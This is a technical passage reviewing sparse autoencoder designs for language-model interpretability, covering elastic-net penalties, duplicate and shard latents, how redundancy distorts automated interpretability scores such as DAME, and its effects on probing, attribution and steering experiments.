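Elastic-net SAEs change the penalty on latent values and leave the angles between decoder directions free. Chaudhry and colleagues designed them to address the instability of sparse codes in dictionaries with similar directions. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda_1\sum_i w_i\lvert z_i\rvert + \lambda_2\sum_i z_i^2 .$$

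The squared term prevents small changes in the activation from causing large shifts between similar latents. The weights $w_i$ adapt the L1 penalty to each latent's use. Training keeps a running average $\bar{z}_i$ of every latent's value, along with a reference level $\bar{z}_{ref}$, the mean of these averages over the most active latents. The weight is then

$$w_i = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\Big(\frac{\bar{z}_{ref}}{\bar{z}_i+\epsilon}\Big)^{\gamma},\; w_{min},\; w_{max}\Big),$$

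where ε is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero and the clip keeps the weight between two limits. Heavily used latents get a light penalty, which reduces shrinkage, and little-used ones get a heavy penalty. Every latent starts with a weight of 1, and the adaptive weights come in gradually after a warm-up period so that they don't kill latents before these have learned anything.

These terms affect duplicates in opposite ways, as a short calculation shows. Suppose a latent with value a is split into two exact copies with value a/2. Each copy's running average is half the original, so its weight rises by a factor of $2^{\gamma}$ if it is not at a limit:

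$$\text{one latent: } \lambda_1 w a+\lambda_2 a^2, \qquad \text{two copies: } 2^{\gamma}\lambda_1 w a+\tfrac12\lambda_2 a^2 .$$

The squared term reduces the penalty for copies, while the adaptive weights increase it. For the most heavily used latents, both weights may stay at the lower limit, leaving only the reduction from the squared term. The penalty could then favour duplicating these dominant latents, where duplicates matter most.

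Splitting a feature into shards does not reduce the squared term, because only one shard fires at a time. Each shard also has a lower running average, which gives it a higher penalty weight. Elastic-net training therefore discourages shards in a way that TopK training does not. The same weights also penalise latents for rare features, even when those latents are not shards.

Chaudhry and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, 16 of them active at a time. Each true direction mixes an individual direction $u_j$ with a "spike" v that all the features share:

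$$d_j = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j+\sqrt{\rho}\,v}{\lVert\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j+\sqrt{\rho}\,v\rVert}.$$

The expected cosine between any two features is ρ. At ρ = 0, all the designs worked reasonably well. The elastic-net SAE had no dead latents and slightly lower explained variance, while TopK had a few dead latents. At ρ = 0.9, over 95% of the TopK latents died at typical sparsity levels, leaving about 50 in use. About 41% of the elastic-net SAE's latents died, leaving roughly 600.

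This is a severe test. If all 16 active features have values near 1, their combined component along v has a squared length of about 230, compared with 1.6 for the components that distinguish them. A learned offset can remove the average of the shared component, but its remaining variation can still be much larger than the components that distinguish the features, so most latents have little error to reduce.

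No SAE in the experiment was trained with the auxiliary loss that standard TopK training uses to reduce dead latents. The result shows a weakness in the selection rule, but the problem is probably less severe in a TopK SAE trained with that loss.

A latent that stays alive is not necessarily useful. Chaudhry and colleagues note that the squared term tends to group similar latents, which can make them harder to interpret. Some of the 600 latents could be sharing the spike instead of representing individual features. On Pythia 70M and Llama 3.1 8B, Chaudhry and colleagues report competitive reconstruction and fewer dead latents without auxiliary methods, but these results don't establish whether the live latents are useful.

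### Directions that are close in the model

The main objection to penalising similarity is that the true features may themselves be similar, as they are in the spiked data. At ρ = 0.9, all 1,024 true directions are close together, but none is a duplicate. An SAE that learned every direction perfectly would have the highest possible redundancy score at a threshold of 0.7, and a penalty would push it away from the true directions.

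Language models may have milder versions of this arrangement, such as "comma" and "period" directions whose shared punctuation component is twice as long as their specific parts. A penalty would favour three perpendicular latents, one for punctuation in general and one for each specific part. These can reproduce both original directions exactly, but every comma would need two active latents instead of one. Similarly, four latents would replace the twelve month latents, with two active for most dates.

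OrtSAE's small loss in reconstruction quality shows that an SAE can usually express the same activations with less similar directions, although doing so takes up one or two slots per token. It does not show that the original directions were far apart in the language model, because the loss should also be small when close directions consist of a shared part and a specific part.

A penalty may also remove some distinctions more than others. If a comma gets only one slot in the perpendicular dictionary, the best choice is the punctuation latent, which leaves only 20% of the squared length unexplained, but that 20% contains everything that distinguishes a comma from a period. When such a fine distinction is rare, a penalty could remove it while barely raising the average reconstruction error. Training OrtSAE on data with known close directions, such as the spiked dictionary at moderate values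 of ρ, would show whether it keeps or discards the parts that distinguish them.

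## Effects on interpretability scores, attribution and interventions

OrtSAE's penalty cut the average similarity between neighbouring latents by almost two-thirds, but its automated interpretability scores hardly changed. Each latent is scored separately, so a latent and its copy can both score well. Redundancy has different effects when researchers use individual latents to detect concepts, explain a model's outputs or change its behaviour.

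### How automated interpretability scoring works

Most versions of the score follow the same steps:

1. Choose a sample of latents, such as the 1,000 live latents that SAEBench uses.
2. Show a language model, the explainer, passages on which a latent fires strongly, and have it write a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation and some held-out passages to a judge, which can be the same model, and have it predict where the latent fires.
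4. Compare the predictions with the latent's real activity, and average the results over all the sampled latents.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, use the SAEBench version, in which the judge gives a yes-or-no answer for each passage. Let $y_p$ be 1 if the latent fires in passage p and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\hat y_p$ be the judge's prediction. With M passages per latent and N latents, the score of a latent and the score of the dictionary are

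$$s_i=\frac1M\sum_{p=1}^{M}\mathbf 1[\hat y_p=y_p],\qquad S=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i .$$

In an older version, which OpenAI published in 2023, the judge predicts a value from 0 to 10 for every token. Yes-or-no answers take far less computation and work with open models. Zhang and Wang put the cost of scoring 1.5 million latents at about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

A high score means that the explanation predicts when the latent fires. The latent may still represent several concepts. Zhang and Wang point out that an explanation can list five unrelated triggers and correctly predict that the latent fires on each of them. The score also doesn't measure what the latent adds to the reconstruction, because neither the explainer nor the judge receives the decoder direction.

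### How copies change the average

Consider an invented dictionary of ten latents. Four are copies that represent the same easy concept and score 0.95 each. The other six represent six different concepts and score 0.70 each. The averages per latent and per concept are

$$\frac{4(0.95)+6(0.70)}{10}=0.80,\qquad \frac{0.95+6(0.70)}{7}=0.74 .$$

The usual average therefore overstates the average score per concept by 0.06, and the dictionary holds seven concepts, not ten. All four copies score well because exact duplicates fire on the same passages, so the explainer receives the same evidence for each and should produce much the same explanation.

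Someone reading the sampled explanations would probably not notice the duplicate latents. A sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 16,384 has a 0.4% chance of including both members of any given pair. Even if the dictionary had 300 duplicate pairs, the sample would contain about one complete pair on average.

Copies do not always raise the average. Let concept c have $n_c$ latents that all score $s_c$, and let $\bar n$ be the mean number of latents per concept. A little algebra gives

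$$S_{latent}-S_{concept}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(n_c,s_c)}{\bar n},$$

where the covariance is taken over concepts. The average per latent is too high if the concepts with more copies are easier to explain, and too low if they are harder. If the four copies in the example had scored 0.45 instead, the average would be 0.60 per latent but 0.66 per concept.

In a typical TopK dictionary, this distortion is probably small. If 4% of the latents belonged to duplicate pairs and scored 20 percentage points higher than the rest, the average per latent would be only 0.4 points too high. The distortion could matter more when researchers compare SAE designs, because score differences between them are also small and some designs have far more near-duplicates than others.

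### Why random passages make an easy test

The choice of held-out passages can also hide an explanation that is too broad. Suppose one latent fires only on "Monday", a near-duplicate fires only on "Friday", and the explainer describes the first as "names of weekdays". If the test has ten passages with "Monday" and ten random passages that mention no weekday, the judge can get all 20 right. If five of the random passages mentioned Friday instead, the judge's accuracy would fall to 75%, while the explanation "the word Monday" would still allow a perfect score.

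Random sampling rarely supplies such passages. If 2% of ordinary passages mentioned a weekday other than Monday, ten random passages would have an 18% chance of including one. Gao and colleagues made a similar objection to the 2023 method, under which an explanation such as "stop" can score well for a latent that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop". This problem gets worse as latents become more specific.

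*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) supports the concern that judges can succeed by using an obvious cue. Jedryszek and Crook examined a TopK SAE trained on Boltz-1, which predicts protein structure. They gave a language model four stretches of protein on which a latent fired and an "intruder" on which it didn't, and asked it to pick the intruder. The language model was right 34.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule based only on which amino acids the latent had fired on was right 36.3% of the time. Of the 17 latents that passed the language model's test, 16 also passed with the simple rule.

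Jedryszek and Crook conclude that tests of more complex biological properties should use intruders with the same amino acids. Their prompt told the judge to start from the amino acids, which may have made it rely on them more. The experiment didn't compare near-duplicate latents, but the same principle applies to the weekday example, where testing whether the explanation is too broad requires giving the judge passages about other weekdays.

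### Testing dominant latents separately

Zhang and Wang designed a different test, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), because an ordinary sample consists mostly of latents that contribute little to the reconstruction. They exclude latents that fire in fewer than 80 sampled sequences, rank the rest by dominance (their average share of the total activation), and test 20 from each quarter of the ranking.

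DAME also replaces yes-or-no answers with a ranking. The explainer gets the 20 sequences on which the latent fires most strongly, without the activation values, and is instructed to use at most 15 words. Groups with strong, medium and weak activation are drawn from the remaining sequences. Each question presents one sequence from each group, and the judge uses the explanation to rank them by activation. A latent's score is the share of questions on which the judge gets the whole order right, so random guessing would score 17%.

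Across all seven SAE designs, the most dominant quarter scored 61.8% and the others averaged 64.1%. The gap was larger for TopK and BatchTopK:

| Design | Most dominant quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Least dominant quarter | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.4% | 64.0% | 64.6% | −5.1 |
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.9% | −5.9 |

The gap is the most dominant quarter's score minus the average of the other three. It was also statistically significant for three of the other five designs, but not for Gated or JumpReLU SAEs. In total, 65.2% of the SAEs scored lower in the most dominant quarter.

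Zhang and Wang checked several other possible causes of the gap. Allowing explanations of 30 or 60 words left it between 4 and 5 points in a set of 28 SAEs, so the length limit was not the cause. The gap was 2.0 to 2.5 points when they compared dominant latents with others that fired about as often. They also tried Mistral-7B and GPT-5.6 Sol in all four combinations of explainer and judge on six SAEs. Dominant latents scored lower on average in every combination, but the gap ranged from 3 to 19 points, so its size is much less certain than its direction.

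The result is also less consistent in larger language models. Among public BatchTopK SAEs for three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, only 42 to 50% had a lower score in the most dominant quarter. Zhang and Wang treat this as extending their finding to larger models, but about half of the SAEs would show such a gap by chance.

On two SAEs where DAME showed gaps of about 12 and 10 points, a yes-or-no test of the same latents showed almost no gap. This suggests that DAME's ranking can reveal differences that the standard yes-or-no score misses. In a separate test on 80 artificial latents, DAME always scored the correct explanation above one that reversed strong and medium activation, while yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22 latents. That test favours DAME, however, because yes-or-no answers don't use differences in activation strength.

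A lower score among dominant latents is not itself evidence of redundancy. Zhang and Wang trained 105 SAEs on artificial data with 128 known concepts and measured how much better each latent matched its best concept than its second best. This margin was significantly smaller for dominant latents in 71 of the SAEs. But only 0.0004% of latent pairs had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, so dominant latents can mix concepts even when the dictionary has almost no near-duplicates.

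DAME corrects how much attention dominant latents get, but it does not remove duplicates, so it would count all four copies in the invented example if they were all in the sample. Zhang and Wang's optional summary score, which weights each latent by its dominance, comes closer to correcting for duplicates. If the seven concepts contributed equally to the total activation and the four copies split their concept's share evenly, each copy would have a weight of 1/28 and every other latent 1/7. The weighted average would then be 0.74, the same as the average per concept, but it would not show that the dictionary held only seven concepts.

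### Probing, ablation and attribution with single latents

The next few results are short calculations, not experiments. In sparse probing, suppose that g shards divide the occurrences of the target concept equally. A classifier with only one of these shards is right whenever the shard fires but finds only 1/g of the occurrences, so its F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot 1\cdot (1/g)}{1+1/g}=\frac{2}{g+1}.$$

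If a feature's occurrences are split evenly among latents that fire on nothing else, each latent's F1 score is 0.67 with two latents and 0.4 with four, even though the SAE as a whole detects every occurrence. Exact duplicates don't have this problem, because each one detects every occurrence. But if a classifier can use only five latents and two are duplicates, it has four distinct sources of information.

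In ablation, a researcher sets a latent to zero and measures how the model's output changes. If two exact duplicates each write half of a feature, ablating one leaves the other half in place. Ablating a shard removes the feature from that shard's tokens but not from the rest. In both cases, the feature could seem less important than it is.

If a researcher deletes a latent before the TopK selection step, its slot goes to the highest-scoring latent that would otherwise not have been selected. This replacement may be a near-duplicate that restores part of the deleted feature. Deleting the latent after selection avoids this.

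Attribution estimates how much each active latent contributed to an output y, such as the logit of a candidate next token (the model's score for that token before it converts scores to probabilities). A common approximation is

$$A_i=z_i\,\langle d_i,\nabla_x y\rangle ,$$

the latent's value times the effect of a small step along its decoder direction. If a feature has a total attribution of 1.0 and four exact copies share it equally, each gets 0.25. A diagram that shows only latents above 0.3 would leave out this feature but include an unrelated one at 0.4. The contributions add up, so summing them over the copies recovers the full 1.0.

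Shards cause a different error. Only one shard fires on a given token, so it receives the full attribution, but its explanation describes the context in which it fires. In Zhang and Wang's colour example, an analyst might conclude that the model relied on gendered language even though the active latent contributed information about colour.

Steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's decoder direction to the activation, should be less sensitive to redundancy. Two latents with the same decoder direction have the same effect when added, so the researcher can use either. Removing a concept is harder because the researcher has to find every latent that represents it.

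### Two latents with different triggers and similar effects

Zhang and Wang used a definite-article latent and a possessive latent to test the effect of adding similar directions. Both latents come from a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and k = 80, trained on the layer 8 residual stream of Pythia-160M. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but the two latents fired together on only 7 tokens in 192 held-out Wikipedia texts, a Jaccard overlap of 0.019.

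To compare the effects of the two latents' decoder directions, Zhang and Wang took 20 unfinished phrases, such as "The committee's primary" and "His ultimate", and kept the 18 on which neither latent was active at the last token. At that token, they added each decoder direction separately, scaled to 5% of the length of a typical activation, and ran the rest of the language model.

Adding either direction made "aim" more likely as the next token. The definite-article direction raised its logit by an average of 0.556, with increases on 15 of the 18 phrases, and the possessive direction raised it by an average of 0.611, with increases on 16. Two control directions came from latents that fired about as often as the original two but had decoder cosines of at most 0.1 with them. The controls raised the logit by only about 0.11 on average, which was 0.472 less than the original directions (95% confidence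 interval 0.347 to 0.597).

The two directions also had similar effects from phrase to phrase, with a cosine of 0.943 between their lists of 18 logit changes. Part of this similarity is expected because most of the changes were positive, and two lists of mostly positive numbers have a fairly high cosine even if they are unrelated. A rough calculation that assumes normally distributed changes gives a cosine of about 0.54 for independent effects with the same proportions of increases, well below the observed value.

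This is good evidence that two latents with different triggers can have similar effects on the model's output. But it comes from a single selected pair, and Zhang and Wang chose the word "aim" after an exploratory search. They compared the effects on that word only, so the two directions might affect the rest of the vocabulary differently. They also added the directions where neither latent would naturally fire. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the language model treats the two latents as one concept in ordinary text.

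### Interventions in nearly perpendicular dictionaries

If similar directions interfere with one another, changing one latent should have fewer side effects in a dictionary whose directions are closer to perpendicular. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tested this with the TopK SAEs that they had trained with a penalty on similarity between all pairs of latents. When a researcher raises latent j by δ, readings along the other latents' directions change too. The total squared change is

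$$I_j=\delta^2\sum_{i\neq j}\langle d_i,d_j\rangle^2 .$$

They prove that, in a simplified linear model, the average of this sum helps limit how far an intervention's effect can differ from the ideal one. Like the penalty, the sum mostly reflects slight similarities. It is about 28 for 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the sizes in their main experiment, and one near-duplicate with a cosine of 0.9 adds only 0.8. No dictionary of this size can have an average below about 27, so the penalty can reduce this interference but cannot come close to eliminating it.

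Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for men's first names in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They took 30 school math problems about men and, whenever the latent for the original name fired, set it to zero and activated another name's latent. An ideal intervention would change the name in the model's answer without disturbing the calculation. They tested every ordered pair of names on every problem, for a total of 3,960 tests.

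The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers with the strongest penalty and in 62.2% with no penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases, and the share of correct answers did not differ significantly. In one example, replacing the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums led the model to write about "Aquaman", but it still reached the correct answer of 624.

Other measures of side effects improved less clearly. Miller and colleagues measured the share of the original answer that also appeared, in the same order, in the new one. This share was 0.763 without a penalty, fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker penalties, and rose to 0.773 with the strongest. The mix of active latents also changed more with the weaker penalties than with none. A steady reduction in interference should not produce this pattern.

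They repeated the test with other concepts and another model. For animals, the new concept appeared in 93.4% of answers with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without one, which they consider comparable. The location test was less informative because locations were often irrelevant to the answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the new name appeared more often as the penalty increased, and the two strongest penalties also removed the old name more reliably.

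The name swaps are the best evidence that less similar directions make interventions more reliable. But a reduction in duplicates may explain little of the improvement, because the penalty acts on all pairs of directions and Miller and colleagues did not count near-duplicates. They also fine-tuned the language model with each frozen decoder, so each penalty strength produced a slightly different model. They trained only one SAE for Gemma at each strength, so their confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

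The penalty changed how well interventions worked but did not significantly change interpretability scores. Wang and colleagues also found only a weak link between interpretability scores and steering performance, in 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each. Across three language models, the Kendall rank correlation between the two was 0.30. If there are no ties, the SAE with the better interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.39 for TopK and 0.32 for BatchTopK. The overall correlation fell to about zero when they chose the latents that most affected the model's confidence in its next token.

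Redundancy is unlikely to explain the weak correlation between interpretability scores and steering performance, since copies of a latent should steer equally well, although Wang and colleagues did not measure redundancy. A simpler explanation is that the interpretability score measures when a latent fires, while steering depends on what the latent adds to the model's activations.

### Measured effects and predicted effects

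Zhang and Wang also looked for effects of redundancy in SAEBench's intervention tests, using up to 246 SAEs. In one test, researchers delete latents to make a model forget dangerous biological knowledge while keeping its general knowledge. A dictionary's redundancy had no significant correlation with its success on this test, although redundant latents should make forgetting harder, because a remaining copy could preserve the dangerous knowledge.

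Two other tests measure whether researchers can change one concept or attribute without affecting others. Success in both correlated mainly with reconstruction quality, with rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.97, although Zhang and Wang had expected low redundancy and high interpretability to help. A combined measure of these two properties had a small positive correlation of 0.23 with the first test at 65,536 latents, and no significant correlation with the second.

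These results give little support to the idea that redundancy is a major reason interventions fail, but they don't rule out an effect. The combined measure cannot separate redundancy from interpretability, and the redundancy of a whole dictionary may differ from that of the few latents changed in a test.

The evidence for each effect therefore varies:

| Effect | Basis |
|---|---|
| Latents with different triggers can have similar effects on the output | Demonstrated for one pair and one output word |
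| Less similar directions make concept swaps more reliable | Measured for names in two language models, without isolating duplicates |
| Copies change the average interpretability score | Follows from arithmetic, but the direction and size depend on how well the copies score |
| Random passages fail to distinguish near-duplicates | Inferred, with related evidence from a protein model |
| Copies and shards weaken single-latent probing, ablation and attribution | Inferred from how the methods work, with little support from the benchmark correlations |

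### Ways to correct for redundancy

The most direct correction is to remove duplicates before sampling, by grouping latents with similar decoder directions and keeping one from each group. The grouping has to cover the whole dictionary, because a sample rarely contains both members of a pair. Jedryszek and Crook merge directions with a cosine similarity above 0.95 before they compare training runs. That threshold is safe for nearly identical latents, but it would leave the definite-article and possessive latents separate.

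Weighting achieves the same correction without discarding any latents. If latent i belongs to a group of $g_i$ latents, including itself, the average per concept and the number of distinct concepts are

$$S_{concept}=\frac{\sum_i s_i/g_i}{\sum_i 1/g_i},\qquad C=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac1{g_i}.$$

In the invented example, these give 0.74 and 7. The average requires group sizes only for the sampled latents, so researchers can correct an existing score with little extra work. Reporting the number of distinct concepts is also useful, because a dictionary could otherwise improve its average by representing fewer concepts well.

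Near-neighbour negatives, which are passages where a latent's nearest neighbours fire but the latent itself does not, address the problem of easy passages. They would lower the score of "names of weekdays" as an explanation for the Monday latent. However, they would not correct the average score for the presence of copies. Exact duplicates always fire together, so neither can supply negatives for the other, and shards can pass easily if their explanations describe their different triggers. Near-neighbour negatives therefore test the precision of an explanation but don't show whether the dictionary needs both latents.

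For shards, scoring the whole group is more informative. If s is the group's shared direction, its combined activity is

$$z_G=\sum_{i\in G} z_i\,\langle d_i,s\rangle .$$

The explainer and judge can then treat $z_G$ as the activity of a single latent. A group that contained the definite-article and possessive latents might get the explanation "determiners", the grammatical class that includes both. Researchers can also use groups for probing, deletion and attribution, which avoids dividing a feature's effect among its copies. But a group can hide real differences between its members, so the individual explanations are still worth keeping.

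All of these corrections except near-neighbour negatives depend on how researchers form the groups. A decoder-cosine threshold of 0.7 would combine the definite-article and possessive latents, but also the latents for "they" and for "he" and "she", whose cosine is 0.76. Linking every similar pair can also put dissimilar latents in the same group. With 36 latents evenly spaced around the time-of-year circle, each is similar to the next, so the whole circle would become one group even though latents on opposite sides point in opposite directions. Requiring every pair within a group to exceed the threshold prevents this.

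When it is unclear whether a group of latents is redundant, researchers could add each latent's decoder direction to the same activations and compare the effects on the whole vocabulary. If the outputs differ consistently, the latents should count as separate concepts, however similar their directions are.
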